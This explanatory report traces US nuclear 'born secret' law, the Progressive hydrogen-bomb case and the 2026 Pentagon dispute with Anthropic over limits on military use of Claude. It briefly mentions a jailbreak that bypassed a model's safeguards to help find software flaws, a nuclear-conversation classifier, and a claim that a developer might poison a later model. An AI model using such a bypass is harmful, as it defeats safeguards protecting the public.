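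Two readers warned the publisher that the War Department would probably consider parts of the manuscript secret. The authors held a press conference against censorship but then agreed to let the department see the manuscript. Chapter 11 alarmed the reviewers because it described setting off a bomb by a "spherically symmetrical implosion". The plutonium bombs worked this way, and even the word "implosion" was taboo among people who worked on weapons.

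Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, saw that officials could not ask for precise deletions without giving the secret away. He advised the War Department to state that the book involved no project work and to say nothing more. Groves insisted that the section on bomb design be removed. William Hutchinson, who ran the project's declassification office, accused the book's writers of having seen secret reports. According to Wellerstein, Stephens answered that their figure for plutonium production came from Niels Bohr in the *New York Times* and that "implosion" was in Webster's dictionary.

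The authors agreed to drop the section in the summer of 1946, before Congress had finished work on the Act. The matter came up again in January 1947, when the new law took effect. William Parsons, who had armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight, heard about the book over drinks with younger members of the Pennsylvania department. He suspected that the authors were testing their guesses on former Los Alamos physicists and called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". He also feared that the atomic energy commissioners could be liable if they let the chapter appear. He apparently did not know that the authors had already cut it.

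The commission now had to worry about the 30 or 40 copies of the original draft and notes in circulation. An FBI agent asked Stephens to list from memory the people who had them, and Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to them. In February 1948 the commission refused to approve the book, saying it did not match what the authors had agreed with the Army. The book came out late that year without the bomb design and attracted almost no attention. Around the same time Robert Vought, one of the graduate students, had to defend his security clearance, partly because he had worked on the book.

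Parsons's suspicion aside, the book is fair evidence that outsiders could work out the principle of implosion within months of Hiroshima. The government kept the book out of print without going to court because the authors had volunteered to show officials the manuscript. They might have done better to publish at once, in early 1946, when it was unclear what law they would have broken. But Wellerstein thinks refusing to cooperate would probably not have won them what a magazine achieved in 1979.

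### What scientists could say about their own work

Scientists inside the programme had less freedom to publish. The commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, and somebody had to review each one before its author could publish it. The commission took more than a year to release a substantial number of them. In August 1948, after pressure from the laboratories, it lifted secrecy restrictions on all mathematics, all instruments, and research in the physical and biological sciences that did not involve fission, weapons or elements above number 90 in the periodic table. Scientists still could not do open research on uranium (number 92), plutonium (number 94) or reactor development.

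The rule also affected public argument about weapons. In March 1950, weeks after Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead, Hans Bethe had an article about the bomb in press at *Scientific American*. According to Quist, the commission asked for cuts, and the magazine removed several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies already printed. Readers would have taken Bethe's account of a weapon as confirmation, whatever his sources, because he had helped design the first bombs.

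University engineers complained too. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that people outside the programme "dare not publish an original thought", because only the declassification staff knew for certain what was still secret. In 1953 Oscar Ruebhausen, speaking for a committee of New York lawyers, had proposed that atomic information be "born free" unless Congress or the commission had a specific reason to restrict it.

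### Britain and Canada

British scientists had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos, and Canada had supplied uranium and housed a joint laboratory. Section 10 ended most of this exchange. The United States could not share information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against destructive uses existed. The talks at the United Nations failed, so Congress never made the declaration. Weapons data were Restricted Data, which the commission could give only to people it had cleared.

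Britain began its own bomb programme in January 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952. William Penney, who had advised the American Target Committee in 1945, led the design work. The secrecy rule delayed Britain, even though it was an ally and its scientists already knew a good deal about the American bomb. The Soviet Union, which had spies at Los Alamos, tested its bomb three years before Britain did.

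Congress relaxed the rule a little in 1951. The United States could share some information on refining ore, developing reactors and producing fissionable material, but only if the National Security Council recommended it and the President determined in writing that it would not endanger the country. The 1954 Act allowed wider agreements, including some on the use of weapons. Close cooperation with Britain on weapon design resumed only in 1958, after Congress amended the law again.

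### What changed in 1954

By 1953 American companies wanted to build power reactors but needed data that the law kept secret. President Eisenhower argued that the restrictions dated from a time when the United States alone had the bomb. Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in August 1954 but left the category of Restricted Data almost unchanged. It added the "design" of weapons to the definition, which had mentioned only their manufacture and use.

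The larger change was to the test for declassifying data. Previously, the commission could release data only if publishing them would not adversely affect national security. The new law allowed release if publication posed no "undue risk", and it required the commission to keep reviewing what was still secret. Quist considers the old test severe, since almost any disclosure might do some slight harm, and credits the new one with the release of a great deal of information over time. In 1955 the commission also began issuing permits that let companies see Restricted Data for civilian work.

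The 1954 Act also created a category that officials later called Formerly Restricted Data. The name is misleading because the information is still secret. The commission and the Defense Department could jointly move information out of the Restricted Data category if it mainly concerned the military use of weapons rather than their design. Officers could then read it with an ordinary military clearance, but the government still could not share it with another country without a formal agreement.

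### Private inventions

Officials were never sure that the rule covered people with no connection to the government. In 1947 the Attorney General told the commission that he saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to include private work. He suggested adding "whatever the source or origin" to the law to remove any doubt. The commission forwarded his letter to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but Congress did not make the change. For the next decade the commission avoided the problem by letting companies have secret data only under contracts that imposed its security rules.

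That stopped working in 1960, when several companies became interested in the gas centrifuge, which might enrich uranium cheaply in small, easily hidden plants. A company that developed one on its own might not need government data, and so might not sign a contract. The commission's staff therefore drafted a regulation requiring a permit to share privately produced Restricted Data. In 1964 they stated for the first time that the category included work by people who had never taken part in a government atomic programme.

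In June 1965 a Justice Department lawyer replied that the department was "not completely satisfied" that the Act applied to such data. The atomic energy committee of the New York City Bar Association later observed that Congress had not clearly considered private research in either 1946 or 1954. After several more drafts the commissioners put the regulation off again in 1969 and never adopted it. Meanwhile they got much of what they wanted by asking. Quist records that four companies stopped private centrifuge research at the commission's request.

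Since 1998 the Energy Department, which now has the commission's powers over secrecy, has required its Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally and in writing that privately produced information is Restricted Data. A Secretary first did so on 26 June 2001, for parts of SILEX, a privately developed process that separates isotopes with lasers. The regulation fits awkwardly with the "born secret" doctrine, since nobody should need to decide that information is secret if it was secret from the start. But it spares private inventors from guessing what the government will claim.

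### *United States v. The Progressive*

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and drew on public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. The magazine sent the department a copy to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them, but the magazine refused.

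The Justice Department sued, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, which would keep the ban in place until the court decided the case. He doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, but thought it might save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from "blind alleys". The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage freedom of the press, while a mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation".

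The magazine appealed, and the Supreme Court refused to speed up the hearing. On 27 August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter containing much the same information. The government got an order stopping a student paper in Berkeley, *The Daily Californian*, from printing it. The next day, 16 September, *The Madison Press Connection* printed it. The Justice Department dropped its case on the 17th, saying there was no longer a secret to protect.

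The appeals judges had heard the arguments four days earlier. Wellerstein writes that they doubted something Morland had put together from readily available sources could be a secret, but they never had to decide. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) contains only a dismissal, dated 1 October. *The Progressive* published the article in November.

People disagree about who won. The Energy Department told Congress in 1980 that it had got courts in Wisconsin and California to enforce the Act. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that judges still look to Warren's opinion in disputes over classified information. But the opinion is a trial judge's provisional ruling in a case the government abandoned, and no other court has to follow it.

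### The First Amendment

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. American courts are particularly hostile to prior restraint, stopping a publication in advance instead of punishing the publisher afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court allowed a few exceptions, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that to block publication, the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

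The born-secret rule restricts information because of its subject, whether or not publishing it would do damage of that kind. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the press, told Congress that this was constitutionally unacceptable. The magazine's lawyers also argued that Morland's facts were already public. They cited a 1945 case in which an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on American aircraft for Germany from magazines, catalogues and other lawful sources.

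The government replied that Congress had specifically authorised injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act, whereas no law had authorised one against the Pentagon Papers. It also argued that those papers were historical, while Morland's article described technology. It said that most of the restricted material in the article was not available in that form in any public source, and that facts that were harmless separately could become dangerous once someone who understood them put them together.

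The argument about putting facts together reasonably describes how people learn to build things, but it also lets officials treat a writer's own reasoning as a government secret. Hansen's letter weakened the argument further by showing that a second amateur had reached much the same result within months, although the lawsuit may have helped him by confirming that Morland was at least partly right.

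Warren accepted most of the government's case, but he did not rule that a subject can be secret merely because Congress has listed it. He compared publishing the article to publishing troop movements in wartime, and found that it would do the kind of damage Stewart had described. The injunction therefore leaves open whether the government could silence someone whose disclosure fell within the definition but would do little harm.

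### Weapon designs from an AI model

A language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, can combine facts from thousands of public documents, much as Morland did by hand. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear weapon may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every fact came from the open literature. If a company publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and users can extract a weapon design from them, the weights themselves might be born secret. If the model stays on the company's servers behind filters, the rule might cover only its output.

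They also think several companies may have made "reason to believe" easier to prove by warning publicly that their models could help people build such weapons. If federal law already covers this danger, it may also override state laws on the same subject.

Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that courts would find liability. That seems too confident, since they rely mainly on Warren's provisional ruling and cite no case about a company that had never seen the design its product disclosed. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), another legal analysis, treats the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research itself. The definition of Restricted Data covers such research only if it concerns nuclear weapons, materials or energy, so Congress would have to pass a new law to classify the rest.

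Even a company that wants to obey cannot easily check a model for secrets it is not allowed to know. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) quotes the AI company Anthropic making this point in August 2025, when it announced joint work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Together with the department's laboratories, they had built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones.

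According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the agency supplied a list of warning signs. The developers tested the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts, and officials then checked whether it had judged them correctly. This partly avoids the problem Bradbury saw in 1946, since officials can mark a conversation as worrying without explaining which statement in it is true. Anthropic said in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it was already using the classifier on conversations with its Claude models and would share the method with other AI developers. It reported 96 per cent accuracy in preliminary testing, which would mean about a dozen mistakes in 300 prompts.

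Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the company's promise security theatre. In her view, a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument would hold if a model could only repeat secrets it had read. But the law also covers a design worked out from public sources, and the government went to court over Morland's article without claiming that he had ever seen a classified document.

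## What authority has the US government claimed over frontier AI laboratories?

In the first week of March 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built a nuclear classifier with Anthropic the year before, ordered the company to stop work. President Donald Trump had just told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. The dispute began over a contract, not nuclear secrecy, and became the main test so far of what the government can demand from a frontier AI laboratory, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

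By late November 2026 the government had shut Anthropic out of military work. For less than three weeks in June, it had also barred foreigners from using two of the company's models. It had threatened to force the company to supply its technology but had not tried to.

### The contract and the two refusals

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

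Military users had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

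In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Anthropic's model, Claude, on a new internal platform and told the company to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its own restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI made it possible to search so much personal data. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense (the administration calls him Secretary of War), ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

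Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. If so, the dispute was about who would decide future cases, not about anything the military planned to do. Michael thought the government, not individual companies, should have the final say.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what they had told each other. In a Washington Post report, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official said Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile. According to the official, Amodei replied, in effect, "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's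 leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that the company had sought any part in military decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until late afternoon on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act of 1950 to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

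The two threats were hard to reconcile, as Lin later pointed out, since one treated Anthropic as indispensable and the other as a danger.

Amodei answered publicly on the 26th. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3.47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted an order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

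### Two laws and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two separate laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in two different courts.

Congress passed the first, Section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 to keep hostile suppliers out of national security systems. It defined the danger as an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert such a system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" the product.

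In San Francisco, Lin heard the case about the first law. She provisionally blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, the government backed away from that claim and argued that the company might poison a later version. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

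Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. But she rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

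On 8 April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during the war with Iran.

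The same court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under the law when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. He accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostile intent, but said the 2018 law did not require any. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the neighboring words "sabotage" and "maliciously", and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked. The article's example of such a contractor is a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

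The judges' reading also does not quite fit the facts. Anthropic trains its models to decline some requests, but the two limits that caused the dispute were contract terms, and Lin found that the company could not enforce them through the software.

The courts disagreed about motive too, and the record partly supports each. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over the "all lawful uses" clause, not its opinions, and noted that officials had tolerated the company's advocacy for years. His finding explains the timing, but it explains less well why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, when ending the contract would have ended the Pentagon's reliance on Claude. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, had said the week of the deadline that "the solution to that problem is to cancel the contract."

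Supporters of the designation think this overlooks a practical problem. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology controlling its lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they may do with it. His objection is a reasonable argument for choosing a different supplier, but nobody disputed that the Pentagon could do that.

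Together the rulings let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, although some may find it simpler to drop the product than to prove they don't use it for military work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's complaint that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant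 the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was replacing Claude, and by September it was about to finish moving its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained in the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. That complaint was broader than the two refusals in the court record.

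Other parts of the government were still dealing with Anthropic. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### What the other laboratories agreed to

In February 2026 officials said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted an "all lawful purposes" standard for unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed an agreement covering classified systems. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater".

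OpenAI nevertheless claims much the same limits that Anthropic insisted on. In a statement on 8 July, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it said its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. It added that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

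Both claims can be true if the Pentagon already regards the forbidden uses as unlawful or against its own policy. In that case, OpenAI has a written promise, but the government still decides what it covers. If the bans go further than the law, it is unclear why the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI but not from another company.

### What each legal instrument allows

The government has several older laws it can apply to an AI developer, and it has used some of them.

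| Instrument | Status by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Defense Production Act: orders to report information | President Biden used it in 2023; Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Defense Production Act: orders to supply a product | Hegseth threatened it in February 2026 but did not use it |
| Exclusion from supply under Section 3252 | Hegseth used it in March 2026; Lin struck it down in August |
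| Exclusion from supply under the 2018 Act | Hegseth used it in March 2026; the D.C. Circuit upheld it in September |
| Export controls on a particular model | The Commerce Department used them in June 2026 and then lifted them |
| Patent secrecy orders | No use against a frontier laboratory is publicly known |
| A legal duty to report security breaches | A federal task force is to study it |

The Defense Production Act lets the President require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of others when necessary for national defence. Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to require developers of very large models to report their training runs and safety tests. Nobody has used the Act to make an AI company supply a model on terms the company had rejected, and experts disagree about whether that would be legal.

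The outcome would depend largely on what counts as the product. The Commerce Department's rules allow a company to refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item ordered. Anthropic could argue that the usage policy is one of its terms and that it does not sell a Claude without limits. The government could reply that it wanted the same model and was only removing two clauses. That reply is strengthened by the fact that the limits were purely contractual, but it would not work if the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to do things it now declines to do. The Act also gives the government no ownership of a company or its models, since Congress let the Act's powers to requisition property lapse in 1953.

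Procurement rules let the government set conditions on what it buys and exclude suppliers that refuse them, but give it no say over what a laboratory builds or sells to anyone else. How much exclusion harms a laboratory therefore depends on its other customers. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of sanctions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, while the appeals judges noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

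Export controls restrict access to technology by foreigners, including those who live in the United States. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had to switch both off for every customer to comply. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

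The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, that helped find flaws in software. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports the company's reply that rival models could do the same without a jailbreak, and that applying such a standard to everyone would halt new releases across the industry. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

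An export control does not give the government the right to use a model or to regulate how Americans use it. For those weeks, though, this limit made little practical difference, because an order about foreigners also took a commercial product away from Americans.

Patent secrecy orders are much narrower. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. Because the system depends mainly on patent applications, a laboratory that keeps its training methods and model weights as trade secrets largely escapes it. The born-secret rule covers unpatented work, but only on nuclear subjects.

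### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against his company, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump at the White House. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, they accepted outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do, with cyberattacks among the main concerns. The accord is voluntary and appears to have no legal force. Trump describes it as industry self-regulation and has ruled out federal regulation, although some of the companies have asked for it.

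On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. (He had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force. His deputies are Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

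Trump's announcement stated no powers for the Force, and nothing released with it gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* summarises the Wall Street Journal's account of the Force's charter, which the newspaper saw. Under the charter, the Force is to review the risks of AI and how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and to recommend improvements under existing law. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the Force will consider whether laboratories should be legally required to report such incidents. The Force's report is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

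So far, the Force can advise the President, but any new obligation on the laboratories would have to come from him, an agency with its own powers, or Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it had no lasting strategy backed by congressional authority. Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with the companies, as risk models did in banking. He also told the Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests that he will be wary of anything likely to slow them down.

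### Proposals for a state project

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running a project to build superhuman AI. He thought private laboratories could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies, and that nobody would leave such a powerful technology to a start-up. He thought the government could run the project without owning the companies. It might contract with them as it does with aircraft makers, or bring them into a joint venture, with the core researchers working in a secure facility.

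That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. It too proposed contracts, with long-term federal funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

Others thought a crash programme would make the country less safe. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would see an American state project as a bid for permanent dominance and might sabotage it. Their argument applies to any visible race for superhuman AI, including one between private companies, but Beijing would find it harder to regard a government programme as ordinary commercial activity.

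In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that came closer to nationalisation. It would make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing, and would have the department draw up options for controlling superhuman AI, including "potential nationalization", though officials would only have to study a takeover. The administration's Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered that November, is a more modest state-run AI project. The Energy Department is to combine the national laboratories' computers and data into a platform for scientific research, with private companies as partners.

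Talk of nationalisation increased in the spring of 2026, after the Pentagon's ultimatum and the announcement of Mythos. Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir spoke publicly about the possibility, and administration officials again discussed the Defense Production Act. The measures the government took that year left the laboratories privately owned. When the government could not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, it bought from Anthropic's competitors.

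## Where does the comparison with AI laboratories hold, and where does it break down?

The Manhattan Project is a good precedent for AI employees who object to their company's military work, but a weaker one for the companies themselves. Unlike the scientists of 1945, a frontier AI laboratory owns its models, sells them to many customers, and can often keep controlling a model after a customer starts using it. But the government can avoid much of that control by buying from a more willing company, as it did in 2026.

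### The precedent at its strongest

People who depend on the state to build a technology tend to lose authority over it early, because they ask for help before they know what they will object to. The physicists went to Roosevelt in 1939 for money and uranium. Two years later, before anyone had chosen a target, he limited decisions about bomb policy to a small group that included nobody from the laboratories. From then on, the scientists could advise only as long as officials wanted their advice. By the time the Chicago group objected in the summer of 1945, the Army owned the plants and hardly needed their laboratory. The scientists ended up in this position without being tricked, since they got something they wanted at most steps.

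In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) lists the people who most changed the bomb's history, and the list fits this account. The scientists on it mostly sped up the bomb's development or kept knowledge of it from spreading, while the people on it who decided how the bomb would be used were politicians. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to America to find out why nobody had acted on the British findings, and got the programme moving. In May 1940 Louis Turner sent Szilard a paper on how to make what we now call plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. Ord admits that the list is subjective and favours actions that were easy to observe.

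An AI laboratory could lose its say over how its technology is used in the same way. Because it wants military customers, it could accept that elected leaders make military decisions, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic did in February 2026, and then sign terms covering uses that nobody has thought of yet. According to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose". The agreement contains language against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance without human oversight, but Google may not "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google has therefore already agreed to lawful military uses that it may later dislike.

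How well the precedent fits a particular laboratory depends on how much it needs the government.

### Who makes the comparison, and who rejects it

People who compare AI with the bomb may mean that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, or that its builders will lose control of it to the state. Someone can doubt that AI is that dangerous and still expect its builders to lose control, since the physicists lost their say mainly because the Army funded and owned the project.

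In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Torenberg (2026) uses the comparison to warn of the danger to state control. Torenberg imagines that a private company owned the bomb in 1945. Its head, Oppenheimer, offers Truman a public demonstration, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near a population centre, while the company keeps an unrestricted arsenal. Torenberg thinks anyone who objects to the government wielding AI must explain who else should have that power.

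That is a fair demand, but Torenberg's story leaves out the main reason the Army could ignore the scientists in 1945, which was that it owned the plants and the bombs. He calls government ownership of the Manhattan Project "just a circumstantial point". In his story, Truman also has only one supplier, whereas the Pentagon had several AI suppliers.

Siegler, in *AI Am Become Death*, wants people to drop the analogy. He complains that Sam Altman of OpenAI has talked about the Manhattan Project, and that Amodei has likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He argues that a nuclear weapon exists to destroy, while AI has good uses as well as bad ones. He also says anyone who takes the analogy seriously should want the government to take over production, which "no one serious" proposes. That is too strong, since two senators proposed in 2025 that officials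 at least study nationalisation. His point about good uses is better, and it means in practice that AI has civilian buyers.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". Atomic scientists founded the federation in 1945 to lobby Congress. In February 2026 it brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, research and philanthropy, with money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Several participants objected to Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project, pointing out that the government is not the main builder of AI systems and cannot manage them through central secrecy or direct control.

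Ord had listed similar differences in 2022: the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies would probably do more of the work. He offered the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", not as a map. The difference about weapons has since weakened, as the military now uses Claude for work including operational planning and cyber operations, according to Anthropic's statement on the dispute.

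| Feature | Manhattan Project, 1945 | Frontier AI laboratories, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The US government paid | Mostly private investors and customers pay |
| Ownership | The government owned the bombs | The company owns the model |
| Customers | One | Many |
| Rivals | No other American supplier; the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later | Several American companies sell competing models |
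| Secrecy | Most workers did not know what they were making | Staff know what they are making, but not what the military does with it on classified networks |
| Workers | Could resign, but not explain why in public | Can resign, publish and organise, within confidentiality agreements |
| Use | One order covered the first attacks | Continuous, in many separate tasks |
| Control after delivery | None | Depends mainly on who holds the model weights |

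### Money, owners and customers

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the Manhattan Project cost under $50 billion, presumably in today's money, and that current investment in AI data centres is over $400 billion. Private companies are spending most of the $400 billion, so they own the results and can sell them to anyone the law allows. The Army was the only buyer of bombs in 1945, whereas Anthropic could be shut out of military work and still sell to other customers.

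The closest 1945 counterpart to an AI company was DuPont, not the Met Lab. DuPont ran the plutonium plant and had skills the Army could not easily replace. But by volunteering to give up its profit and patents, it had also given up most of the bargaining power it might have had.

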